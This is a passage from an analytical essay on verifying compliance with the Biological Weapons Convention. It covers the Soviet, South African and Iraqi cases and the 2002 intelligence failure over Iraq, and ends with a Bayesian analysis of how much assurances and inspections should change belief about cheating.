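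Russian pathologists also found from the autopsies that the victims had inhaled the spores, as Meselson (1993) had already reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*.

Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. They prove where the spores came from, but Meselson and colleagues say that what the laboratory was doing with them "remains to be learned". Officials at the facility claimed they were developing a better vaccine. Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. This explains the leak, but the same mistake could just as easily have happened in a vaccine laboratory.

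The doctors who visited in 1988 reported 64 deaths, close to the team's count of 66, but gave a false cause. If an outsider had been able to check the number of deaths, the Soviet account would have looked more reliable than it was.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, while Sverdlovsk was still in dispute, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said there was physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies had used toxin weapons in South-East Asia. The allegation became known as yellow rain. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by sickness and death. A university laboratory had also reported finding fungal toxins in plant samples obtained by American officials.

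A reader in 1981 had good reason to take this seriously, because many witnesses told similar stories and a laboratory result seemed to support them. But the result came from very few samples, and other laboratories had not repeated it.

Over the next few years, British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and failed to find the poisons. Meanwhile, the bee-dropping explanation for the yellow spots gained support. The spots consisted largely of digested pollen, and in 1984 Meselson and a bee specialist watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop showers of yellow faeces over a wide area. When American officials interviewed refugees again, they could not confirm the original stories. People may well have died of disease or in attacks with ordinary weapons, and a few analysts still think there was some chemical attack. The physical evidence Haig relied on doesn't support the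 accusation, but the United States has never withdrawn it.

American agencies were right about the source of the Sverdlovsk outbreak and probably wrong about yellow rain. Meselson found the false Soviet story about meat plausible but rejected the American one about toxins. An outsider who trusted either side throughout would have got one of the two cases wrong. Scientists settled both questions by investigating on site, though they did not get to Sverdlovsk until 13 years after the outbreak.

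### A defector and a confession

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Soviet research institutes for biological weapons, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October. Zilinskas gives March, which is hard to reconcile with when the news alarmed Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes government documents, Soviet officials began preparing for awkward questions that winter. In an internal memorandum of 19 December 1989, officials noted that people at home and abroad kept asking about Sverdlovsk, and recorded a high-level discussion of how to reply.

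Pasechnik was a single source, and defectors sometimes exaggerate because their new hosts value them for what they know. But he had run part of the programme, and British and American officials could question him at length and compare his answers with other intelligence. The two governments found him convincing enough to send Moscow a joint protest in March 1990. They made it privately, so most members of the treaty learned nothing new.

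President George H. W. Bush did not mention the programme to Gorbachev when they met at Malta in December 1989. But between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times, according to Leitenberg. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but papers from the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, show that he knew it did. Its members had been discussing the programme since November 1986 under the name "special problems". They considered a proposal to destroy the stocks and keep everything else, which would have removed the clearest evidence of a violation while the violation continued.

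Anyone judging Gorbachev by his record would probably have believed his denials. He had made large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons against the wishes of his defence ministry. Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev was politically weak by 1990 and that his military officials habitually lied to him. That may explain why he didn't close the biological weapons programme, but he knew enough about it to realise that his denials were false. Smithson says that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev even approved a billion-dollar plan to expand it.

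In 1992, under American pressure, President Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had continued until March of that year. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's party chief during the outbreak.

A government's confession is better evidence than its denial, because a government that has complied with the convention has no obvious reason to confess to violating it. The only people Yeltsin had a motive to blackmail or embarrass were his predecessors, yet he said the violation had continued into his own presidency. Together with the defectors' accounts, his confession left little doubt that the Soviet programme had existed.

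Yeltsin promised to abolish the Soviet programme, but the officers who had run it kept their posts. After further defections, the American and British governments said that work was still going on in September 1992. Russian officials have since retracted Yeltsin's confession and now say the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### Why the programme grew

Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not establish what military purpose the Soviet weapons were meant to serve. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes Soviet plans to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of plague. But Leitenberg says the Soviet Union could not have delivered biological weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska, which would leave Europe as the likely target.

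Zilinskas looks for the explanation in Soviet domestic politics. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin's government had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who was well connected in the party, wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering and seems to have concluded that the armed forces were the most likely source. Former colleagues credit him with saying that if you offered the party leadership ten medicines you would get nothing, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure that Ovchinnikov said it.

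Ovchinnikov had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had been in charge of biological weapons since 1954. By the late 1960s some of Smirnov's colleagues in the defence ministry thought the programme achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Smirnov could now cite new techniques in reply. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military detail and left such decisions to the ministry. Because of the secrecy, few people who might have objected knew about the programme.

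Soviet officials may also have thought that the Americans were cheating. In briefings, the KGB had told all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. He complained that the visit had been superficial, and a reporter who covered it wondered whether the Soviet party still suspected a hidden programme. Soviet officers also read American publications. When an American army journal printed an article in 1970 about weapons that would affect particular ethnic groups, they may have taken it as government policy, since a Soviet article like that would have needed official approval.

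This belief may not have gone deep. The KGB held its briefings partly to motivate the staff, and some of the scientists found them crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known that the American programme was over, although he infers this from their access to information and has no document to prove it. In two decades Soviet intelligence never located an American weapons site. CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* recounts that the Soviet government had been falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949. Its officials were therefore used to making such charges without believing them. Probably many people in the laboratories were convinced, and the people at the top had less excuse for believing it.

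American intelligence may have made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they sent messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its work on them. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the Americans. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work at about the time the false reports were arriving, and Garthoff (2000) argues in *Polyakov's Run* that the reports may have encouraged it to do so.

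The timing supports this argument less than it first seems to. Leitenberg, who calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish", says that the White House and the CIA found out about it early in 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of the year. That was before the Central Committee approved the expansion. Soviet officials could still have believed the messages at the end of the year, and the Americans could not retract them without exposing their agents. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the false reports. But those papers date from at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is only weak evidence that the reports did not influence it.

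A better objection is that the Soviet programme was already more than forty years old and had powerful supporters who wanted it for their own reasons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude in their book only that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief, and the evidence supports little more.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Soviet leaders cheated because they thought the United States was cheating, inspections of American laboratories might have removed their reason. If they did so because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted a programme, reassurance about the Americans would have done little, and only a serious risk of getting caught might have stopped them. The second explanation seems to account for more of what happened, including why the programme survived under Gorbachev, when relations with Washington were much better.

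### The Trilateral visits

Before Yeltsin's confession, the Soviet Union had agreed to exchange some visits. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Alibek visited American sites that December. In the Trilateral Statement, signed with Britain and the United States in Moscow in September 1992, Russia promised to open its military biological facilities as well.

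The three governments began with non-military sites. American and British teams visited several in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some that belonged to drug companies. Military institutes were to come next, but the governments could not agree on the rules for visiting them. Russian officials wanted equivalent access to American facilities, some of them abroad. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators dragged out the talks between 1993 and 1996 until they failed, while Yeltsin lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. The visits stopped without ever being formally cancelled.

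Foreign money achieved more than the Trilateral Statement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to civilian work. This regularly brought in foreigners, who were eventually satisfied that the institutes were doing legitimate research and business. Russia benefited from this arrangement because its scientists badly needed the money, whereas the Trilateral visits offered its generals nothing they wanted.

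The three main military institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad near Moscow, and Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), stayed closed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought it possible in 2012 that Russia was keeping parts of an offensive programme there, but also that things were "better than might be feared". In 2016 Zilinskas was more worried, partly because Vladimir Putin had said that Russia would develop new weapons using technologies that included genetics, though that remark was vague. The visits covered the parts of the old programme that Russia was most willing to show, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

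### Project Coast in South Africa

South Africa signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In 1981 its armed forces started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. The biological work took place at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories near Pretoria, which posed as a private company and did some commercial research. Officers justified the programme as protection against chemical attack by the Soviet-backed forces that South Africa was fighting in Angola. But scientists from Roodeplaat later testified that much of their work was meant for killing individual opponents of apartheid, the country's system of white rule.

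Project Coast was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, with one main biological laboratory and no plans for mass production on a similar scale. Its size made it easier to miss, and someone judging South Africa in the mid-1980s would have had almost no specific evidence of it. The government was isolated, fighting wars and willing to murder its opponents, which was a reason for suspicion but not evidence of a laboratory.

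Project Coast came to light in stages, mostly because South Africa was changing. In 1992 President F. W. de Klerk ordered a general to investigate secret military units, then forced out a number of officers. The government ended the programme soon after. American and British diplomats raised it privately with de Klerk in 1994, shortly before the country's first democratic election, and then with his successor, Nelson Mandela. The public learned little until January 1997, when police arrested Basson on drug charges and found trunks full of documents from the programme. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the new government had set up to investigate abuses under apartheid, held public hearings on Project Coast in 1998. The programme had begun 17 years earlier, and none of the convention's procedures had helped expose it.

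South Africa had also built nuclear weapons in secret. De Klerk announced in 1993 that the country had made six and dismantled them, and international inspectors came to check. No comparable body existed to check what had happened at Roodeplaat. Officials said they had destroyed the material, and other governments had to decide whether to believe them. In Iraq, by contrast, UN inspectors were by then looking for a biological programme that the government denied having.

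## What did Iraq show about belief with and without inspectors?

Iraq issued false assurances about biological weapons in the early 1990s, and UN inspectors gradually forced it to retract them. By 2002, when inspectors had been out of the country for nearly four years, Iraq was saying that it had no such weapons left. This was essentially true, but American intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq was lying.

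Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it had done most of its weapons work before it became a full member. Its main obligations after the war came from the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms, which required it to declare its biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles and let outsiders supervise their destruction. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with nuclear weapons.

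### Thirty-nine tons of growth media

Iraq at first declared no biological weapons. In 1992, and again in March 1995, it said that ten people had done a little defensive research in the late 1980s and then stopped.

Inspectors could not disprove Iraq's account by looking at buildings. They were suspicious of a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraqi officials said was built to make animal feed. It had expensive safety features that a feed plant did not need, no foreign contractor had ever visited it, and Iraq had falsified the paperwork for some of its imported equipment. But the Iraqi government was secretive about many things, and the plant could have served civilian or military purposes. UNSCOM had 16 cameras there by spring 1995 and still could not show what the plant was for.

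In autumn 1994 the inspectors began comparing what Iraq had bought with what it could show it had used. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, describes this as an attempt at a "material balance". That December they asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq. According to the Jewish news agency JTA, Israel supplied documents showing that a British company had sold Iraq ten tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria.

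Iraq bought far more growth media than its hospitals needed to diagnose infections, which would have been an innocent use. According to UNSCOM's April 1995 report, Iraq imported nearly 39 tons in 1988 alone (United Nations, 1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was enough for almost two centuries, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

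Iraqi officials said that a government purchasing agency had bought the media for hospitals and had ordered too much by mistake. The inspectors checked this explanation and found that the media had arrived in drums far larger than hospitals use, and that the order did not include the types hospitals need most. The health ministry had also kept buying small packs through its usual channel. UNSCOM had information about further large purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made a single mistake hard to believe.

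About 22 tons were still in storage. Officials said the other 17 had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. They also said that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and that the affected hospitals had received no replacements, although plenty remained in the warehouse. Iraq produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

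The inspectors still had not found a weapon. They concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the material to make biological agents. That seems about right, because an innocent explanation required an enormous ordering error, repeated in later years, and riots that destroyed every delivery. But the inspectors could not tell from the missing media whether Iraq had put any agent into weapons, or whether it still had any.

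Iraq resisted for a few more months. The United Nations (1995) reported in June that Iraqi officials had told UNSCOM they would settle the biological questions only after the inspectors had closed all the other files. When Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, visited Baghdad at the end of May, the officials refused to meet the biological experts he had brought.

On 1 July 1995, in a short oral presentation, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme from 1986 to 1990 and had produced agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. The growth media had made Iraq's earlier account untenable, and economic sanctions gave it a reason to change that account. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said his government would now address the subject because it had found positive elements in UNSCOM's latest report, in which UNSCOM judged most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons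 complete.

Iraq submitted a written version on 4 August. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures to account for the missing media. By then Iraqi officials knew which discrepancy they had to explain, so they could confess only enough to explain it.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan. He had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods. At the time, Iraq was threatening to stop cooperating with UNSCOM unless the Security Council made progress towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month.

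The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) contains UNSCOM's account of what followed. Within a week Iraq dropped its ultimatum and invited Ekéus back, blaming Kamel for hiding information. On 17 August it withdrew the declaration it had submitted 13 days earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs (it later said 157) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed Ekéus to a farm he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about the nuclear programme.

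Iraq admitted to an offensive programme five weeks before Kamel defected, so he cannot be credited with the whole discovery. In December the United Nations (1995) said the admission confirmed what UNSCOM had believed for some time. Kamel's departure led to the disclosure of the weapons themselves and the documents. Ekéus did not question him until after the August talks in Baghdad, so Iraq made its largest admission before the inspectors had heard anything from him. Presumably Iraq's leaders expected Kamel to talk and wanted to speak first.

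The Soviet leadership kept denying its programme for more than two years after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, while Iraq's denial lasted ten days after Kamel defected. Sanctions account for some of the difference, but inspectors were also in Iraq and could follow up whatever Kamel told them.

The new information contradicted nearly everyone's estimates. Before the Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq now admitted to about 30,000. In UNSCOM's final reports, published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), the inspectors wrote that Iraq had "very substantially misled" them for four years. They had to revise their earlier favourable findings, most of which they had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

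### Destruction that nobody could confirm

Iraq destroyed its biological weapons long before it admitted having them. American investigators concluded after the 2003 war that the first UN inspections had been more intrusive than Saddam expected, and that in 1991 he told Kamel to destroy the stocks so that nobody would find them. The inspectors therefore seem to have helped disarm Iraq four years before they could prove that it had possessed biological weapons.

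The ceasefire terms required international supervision, but Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret and could not document the destruction afterwards. It had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the real number was 83, to conceal that it was making its own engines. Physical evidence suggested that Iraq had kept some of the biological warheads after the date on which it said it had destroyed them.

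UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996 but never completed a full account of the biological programme. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that the inspectors either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose and that Iraq controlled most of the information. Requiring Iraq to prove its compliance was a fair way to decide when to lift sanctions but a poor way to judge whether the weapons existed, because a government that had secretly destroyed its stocks and kept bad records would also have failed the test.

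### The estimate of October 2002

The inspectors left in December 1998. For about a year afterward, American agencies acknowledged that they had no reliable intelligence showing renewed production, although they expected Iraq to expand its biological work. They wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons.

In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), they wrote that Iraq had a large, concealed production capability and mobile facilities that could evade detection. They judged that within three to six months these facilities could probably produce as much as Iraq had made in total before the Gulf War. The public saw only an unclassified version until July 2003, when the White House released excerpts of the original. The Australian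 Parliament later printed the excerpts with the previously missing words marked.

*Explaining Uncertainties*, part of a 2004 report by the Senate intelligence committee, lists the high-confidence judgements. One reads, "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs." An agency can reasonably be sure that something exists without detecting it, but only if it has other good evidence.

The main evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service passed his statements to the American Defense Intelligence Agency. President George W. Bush later appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to investigate the failure. According to its 2005 *Case Study*, the agency circulated almost 100 of Curveball's reports about mobile facilities between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable.

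Three other informants seemed to support him, but each had provided just one report on the subject. One retracted his story in 2003. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another, who had links to an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator, but analysts started using his report again two months later. The estimate attributed its claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources, so readers could not tell how much of it depended on one man.

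Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball. In autumn 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence, so he did not think the warning was very important. Senior officials later disagreed about who had passed it on, but nobody gave it to Secretary of State Colin Powell. In February 2003, Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons, a claim that relied mainly on Curveball, as the National Security Archive notes.

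The CIA could not question Curveball until March 2004. By then, travel records had shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a mobile facility. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret work had begun there. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

### The inspectors return, and the search after the war

Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002. They now belonged to UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM and was led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his teams had looked into the reports of mobile facilities and had found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, but so far no evidence of banned activity. The inspectors left Iraq less than two weeks later, just before the American-led invasion.

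UNMOVIC had less than four months to inspect a large country, and vehicles are harder to find than factories. It also could not settle the old questions about what Iraq had destroyed in 1991. Its failure to find a programme was therefore only moderate evidence that there was none. But this was the first evidence from inside suspected sites in four years, and it should have made the American agencies somewhat less confident. In an assessment of February 2003, the CIA still judged that Iraq had a wide range of biological agents.

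After the invasion, the United States sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. The group could search sites and question officials without permission from an Iraqi government. It concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent soon afterwards. It found no mobile facilities. Coalition forces had captured two suspicious trailers, but the group judged that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

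The Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported small-scale work by the intelligence service after 1996, and thought that some of Iraq's activities suggested it wanted to resume the programme one day. But it found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new programme after 1996 or done any biological work for military purposes. The estimate had claimed that a large programme was already running.

### How fruitless searches became evidence of hiding

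In a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Silberman-Robb panel told Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The panel traced much of the error to what analysts already believed. They had what statisticians call a strong prior, meaning that before considering new evidence they were already almost certain Iraq had kept its weapons.

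Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall at the site where Curveball said the mobile facilities operated, across the route he said the vehicles used. The wall was good evidence that his story was false, but analysts suggested that it might be a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to fool American satellites.

Another informant named a site near Baghdad, but satellite pictures showed no mobile facility there. Analysts took this to mean that Iraq was hiding it. The CIA reasoned the same way about UNSCOM's inspections, writing in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches" showed the mobile units were "well hidden". When Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in 2002, analysts thought it did so partly because it was confident it could hide its work.

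Each of these explanations could have been right, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But together they left almost nothing that could count against the theory that the facilities existed, because even a failure to find them was treated as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding them. If a search has any chance of finding a facility that exists, finding nothing makes it at least a little less likely that the facility is there, and the better the search, the less likely it becomes.

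Intelligence officers also tended to dismiss as disinformation the statements of several informants who said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left. One informant explained that Iraq would never admit to having none, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. The Iraq Survey Group later reached a similar conclusion, finding that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous. In 12 years, the intelligence agencies produced no paper on whether he might have destroyed his weapons.

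The error about biological weapons also spread to the assessment of chemical weapons. An analyst told the panel that he and other specialists had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme, but Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. To readers of the estimate, the two findings would have seemed to support each other, although the chemical finding was largely based on the biological one.

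### Suspicion and near certainty

Defenders of the agencies reply that anyone would have suspected Iraq. It had used chemical weapons, lied about biological ones for four years, obstructed inspectors and failed to account for what it said it had destroyed. Other countries' intelligence services also thought it had banned weapons. Probably only six or seven senior Iraqi officials knew it had none, and Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them so in late 2002. Before then, an American spy among those generals would probably have reported that Iraq had banned weapons.

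The Silberman-Robb Commission accepts most of this, and anyone judging the case fairly should too. In 2002 it was reasonable, though wrong, to think that Iraq probably had some hidden biological weapons, and even a careful analyst might not have reached the right answer.

But Iraq's record does not explain why the agencies became so sure. They had known nearly all of it in the late 1990s, when they wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. The main change was Curveball. The record was good evidence that Saddam's government would lie if it had something to hide, but not that it had mobile facilities in 2002.

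Analysts also told the panel that they had leaned towards assuming the worst because war was approaching and American troops would have to face whatever Iraq had. Preparing soldiers for a fairly unlikely danger is sensible, but the analysts did not tell readers that they were assuming the worst, and some of those readers were deciding whether to invade. The panel found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions.

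American agencies underestimated Iraqi production by a factor of about thirty in 1990 and later overestimated it. Both times, they had no inspectors in Iraq and relied on assumptions instead. The first mistake made the second more likely, because analysts who had missed a large programme were determined not to miss another.

### What a voluntary treaty would lack

UNSCOM's success is weaker evidence for inspection under the Biological Weapons Convention than it may seem. Iraq admitted the inspectors because it had lost a war and the Security Council had ordered it to. They could arrive without notice, install cameras, fly over sites, interview staff and demand records. Between April and October 1995 they made more than 150 visits to biological sites, including over 20 to Al Hakam. The Council also required other governments to provide information, which helped the inspectors investigate Iraq's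 growth media.

Nobody has imposed such conditions on the convention's other members. They can refuse a visit or leave the treaty, and they don't face an oil embargo that will end only when they answer inspectors' questions. Iraqi officials openly said they were cooperating to get sanctions lifted, and they threatened to stop when this did not seem to be working. Even with these advantages, UNSCOM needed four years to get a partial confession from Iraq.

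In other ways Iraq was an unusually hard case. Its government had destroyed evidence and had a reason to keep its neighbours uncertain. A state that joined an inspection system to reassure others would probably keep its records and show them to inspectors. Future inspectors could also copy UNSCOM's comparison of purchases with use more easily than the rest of its work, because it does not require a defeated country. It does require exporting governments to hand over their companies' sales records. The Security Council could order this in Iraq's case, but members of a voluntary treaty would have to agree to it.

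## How much should an assurance change what one believes?

Iraq's assurances about biological weapons were false in 1992 and essentially true in 2002, but a listener could not have told this from the statements alone. One can use Bayes's rule, a basic theorem of probability, to calculate how much such statements should change one's beliefs.

### Bayes's rule

Applying Bayes' rule starts with a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before considering new evidence. Suppose the claim is that a state is cheating. The person estimates how probable the evidence would be if the state were cheating, and divides that by how probable it would be if the state were complying. The result is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes cheating more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged. The updated probability is called the posterior.

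The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30 per cent is odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds turns them back into a probability.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied the rule to American disputes about Soviet compliance. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations of various treaties, and the Arms Control Association, which favoured the treaties, answered each charge. O'Neill counted six disputes that were mainly about facts, including the Sverdlovsk outbreak and yellow rain. He pointed out that even if both sides had agreed on the strength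 of the evidence, they could rationally have reached different conclusions because their priors differed. A prior based on real experience of the other government's aims and political culture is not mere prejudice.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, an observer thinks a state has a 30 per cent chance of running a secret weapons programme. Its figures are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a government is cheating, and that 99 per cent of compliant governments and 97 per cent of cheating ones declare that they comply. The likelihood ratio of a declaration is 0.97 divided by 0.99, or about 0.98. A declaration therefore lowers the odds of cheating from 0.43 to 0.42, and the probability from 30 per cent to about 29.6 per cent.

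A refusal to give the assurance would be more informative than giving it. In the example, cheats refuse three times as often as compliers, so a refusal should raise the estimated probability of cheating from 30 per cent to 56 per cent. In practice, a missing reply is harder to interpret. Many members of the convention send no yearly return, and probably most of them lack the staff or the interest to fill in the forms, which can be true of any government, whether or not it complies.

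Now suppose that inspectors visit. They have a 60 per cent chance of raising an alarm if the state is cheating (the detection probability) and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if it is complying. A clean inspection therefore happens 40 per cent of the time if the state is cheating and 95 per cent of the time if it is complying, a likelihood ratio of about 0.42. An observer who initially puts the probability of cheating at 30 per cent should lower it to about 15 per cent. Five clean inspections, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 0.42 five times and lower the probability to about 0.6 per cent. If the first inspection raises an alarm instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.05, or 12, and the probability rises to about 84 per cent.

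The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection probability. O'Neill reports that in 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a scale on which American intelligence agencies rated verification "high confidence" if it had at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill objected that an agency could get a perfect score on such a scale by declaring a violation however weak the evidence. If the inspectors in the example raised an alarm at 60 per cent of compliant states as well, an alarm would be no evidence of a violation.

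A second observer, who has a 90 per cent prior that the same state is cheating, should respond to the same evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 30% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assurance | 0.98 | 29.6% | 89.8% |
| One clean inspection | 0.42 | 15% | 79% |
| Five independent clean inspections | 0.013 | 0.6% | 11% |
| An alarm at the first inspection | 12 | 84% | 99% |

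The assurance leaves the two observers 60 percentage points apart, as they were before it. Five clean inspections bring them to within about ten points of each other, and the suspicious observer ends up less worried than the other was at the start.

An observer who can't settle on a single prior can try a range of them and check whether the conclusion holds throughout. Beaumont and Huth (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, developed a method for doing this when there are few or no data, and tried it on a model of an arms inspection. In the example above, any prior between 10 and 50 per cent gives a posterior of 1.3 per cent or less after five independent clean inspections, so the exact prior hardly matters. After only an assurance, the posterior still ranges from roughly 10 to 49 per cent.

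Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have built a similar model for inspections under nuclear treaties. The model starts from the inspecting side's prior trust and revises it as data arrive. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this statistical confidence from the confidence the State Department expresses in its own determinations. The difference matters when reading the department's findings on Russia or Iran, which come without probabilities.

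### Why inspections are seldom independent

The figure of 0.6 per cent assumes that each inspection has a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, whatever happened at the others. Real inspections usually share staff, equipment and a list of sites, and the government being inspected may use the same trick every time.

Suppose that one cheating government in three has a hiding place that inspectors will never find. Inspections of these governments raise an alarm only 5 per cent of the time, the same false-alarm rate as for compliant states. Inspectors catch the remaining cheats on 87.5 per cent of visits. The average detection probability is still 60 per cent, and one clean inspection still lowers a 30 per cent prior to about 15 per cent. But five clean inspections now lower it only to 12.5 per cent, and more will never take it below that. An observer who started at 90 per cent would never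 get below 75 per cent.

Beaumont, Day and colleagues, in *An in-depth case study*, modelled an inspection that has this problem. Inspectors must confirm that a closed box contains a nuclear weapon without learning how the weapon works. They use a device that shows a green light if it detects the right kind of plutonium and a red light otherwise. The host country builds the devices, and the inspectors choose some at random to use and others to take away and check for tampering. Examining more devices helps the inspectors detect tampering. But if the host has put some other suitable plutonium in the box, devices that work properly will still show green, so the inspectors need a different kind of check, such as a monitor at the door that detects radioactive material going in or out.

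In *Hints and Evidence*, Newton (2024) criticises evaluating a verification system by adding up the performance of its parts, because this ignores how the parts affect one another. A second inspection is most useful when it could catch something the first was bound to miss.

### The argument about assurances

The example leads to an argument about treaties that rely on assurances:

1. Cheating governments give the same assurances as compliant ones, almost as often.
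2. Evidence that is almost equally probable either way should barely change anyone's belief.
3. So an assurance should barely change anyone's belief about whether a government is cheating.
4. So anyone who is confident after hearing an assurance, whether of cheating or of compliance, must have got that confidence from somewhere else.

Supporters of inspection may want to add a fifth step, that the confidence has to come from verification.

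The second step applies Bayes's rule, but the first is a claim about how governments behave, and the convention's history supports it. The Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq all gave false assurances for years. The U.S. State Department believes that Russia now has an offensive programme, and reports that Russia has consistently declared "nothing new" about its biodefence research in its yearly returns. A compliant government whose research had not changed could declare the same thing.

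The argument applies equally to people who expect cheating. An observer who calls an assurance a lie has not found evidence of a violation, because an honest government would have given the same assurance. In the example, the declaration gives the person who starts at 90 per cent no further support for that estimate.

The first four steps seem right, but the fifth does not follow from them, because verification is only one possible source of confidence.

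### Incentives and past conduct

Kiribati, a small Pacific island state, has little industry and no obvious reason to want biological weapons. It is reasonable to be almost sure that it complies, although nobody has inspected it. The same is true of many other members, so the fifth step is false as a general rule.

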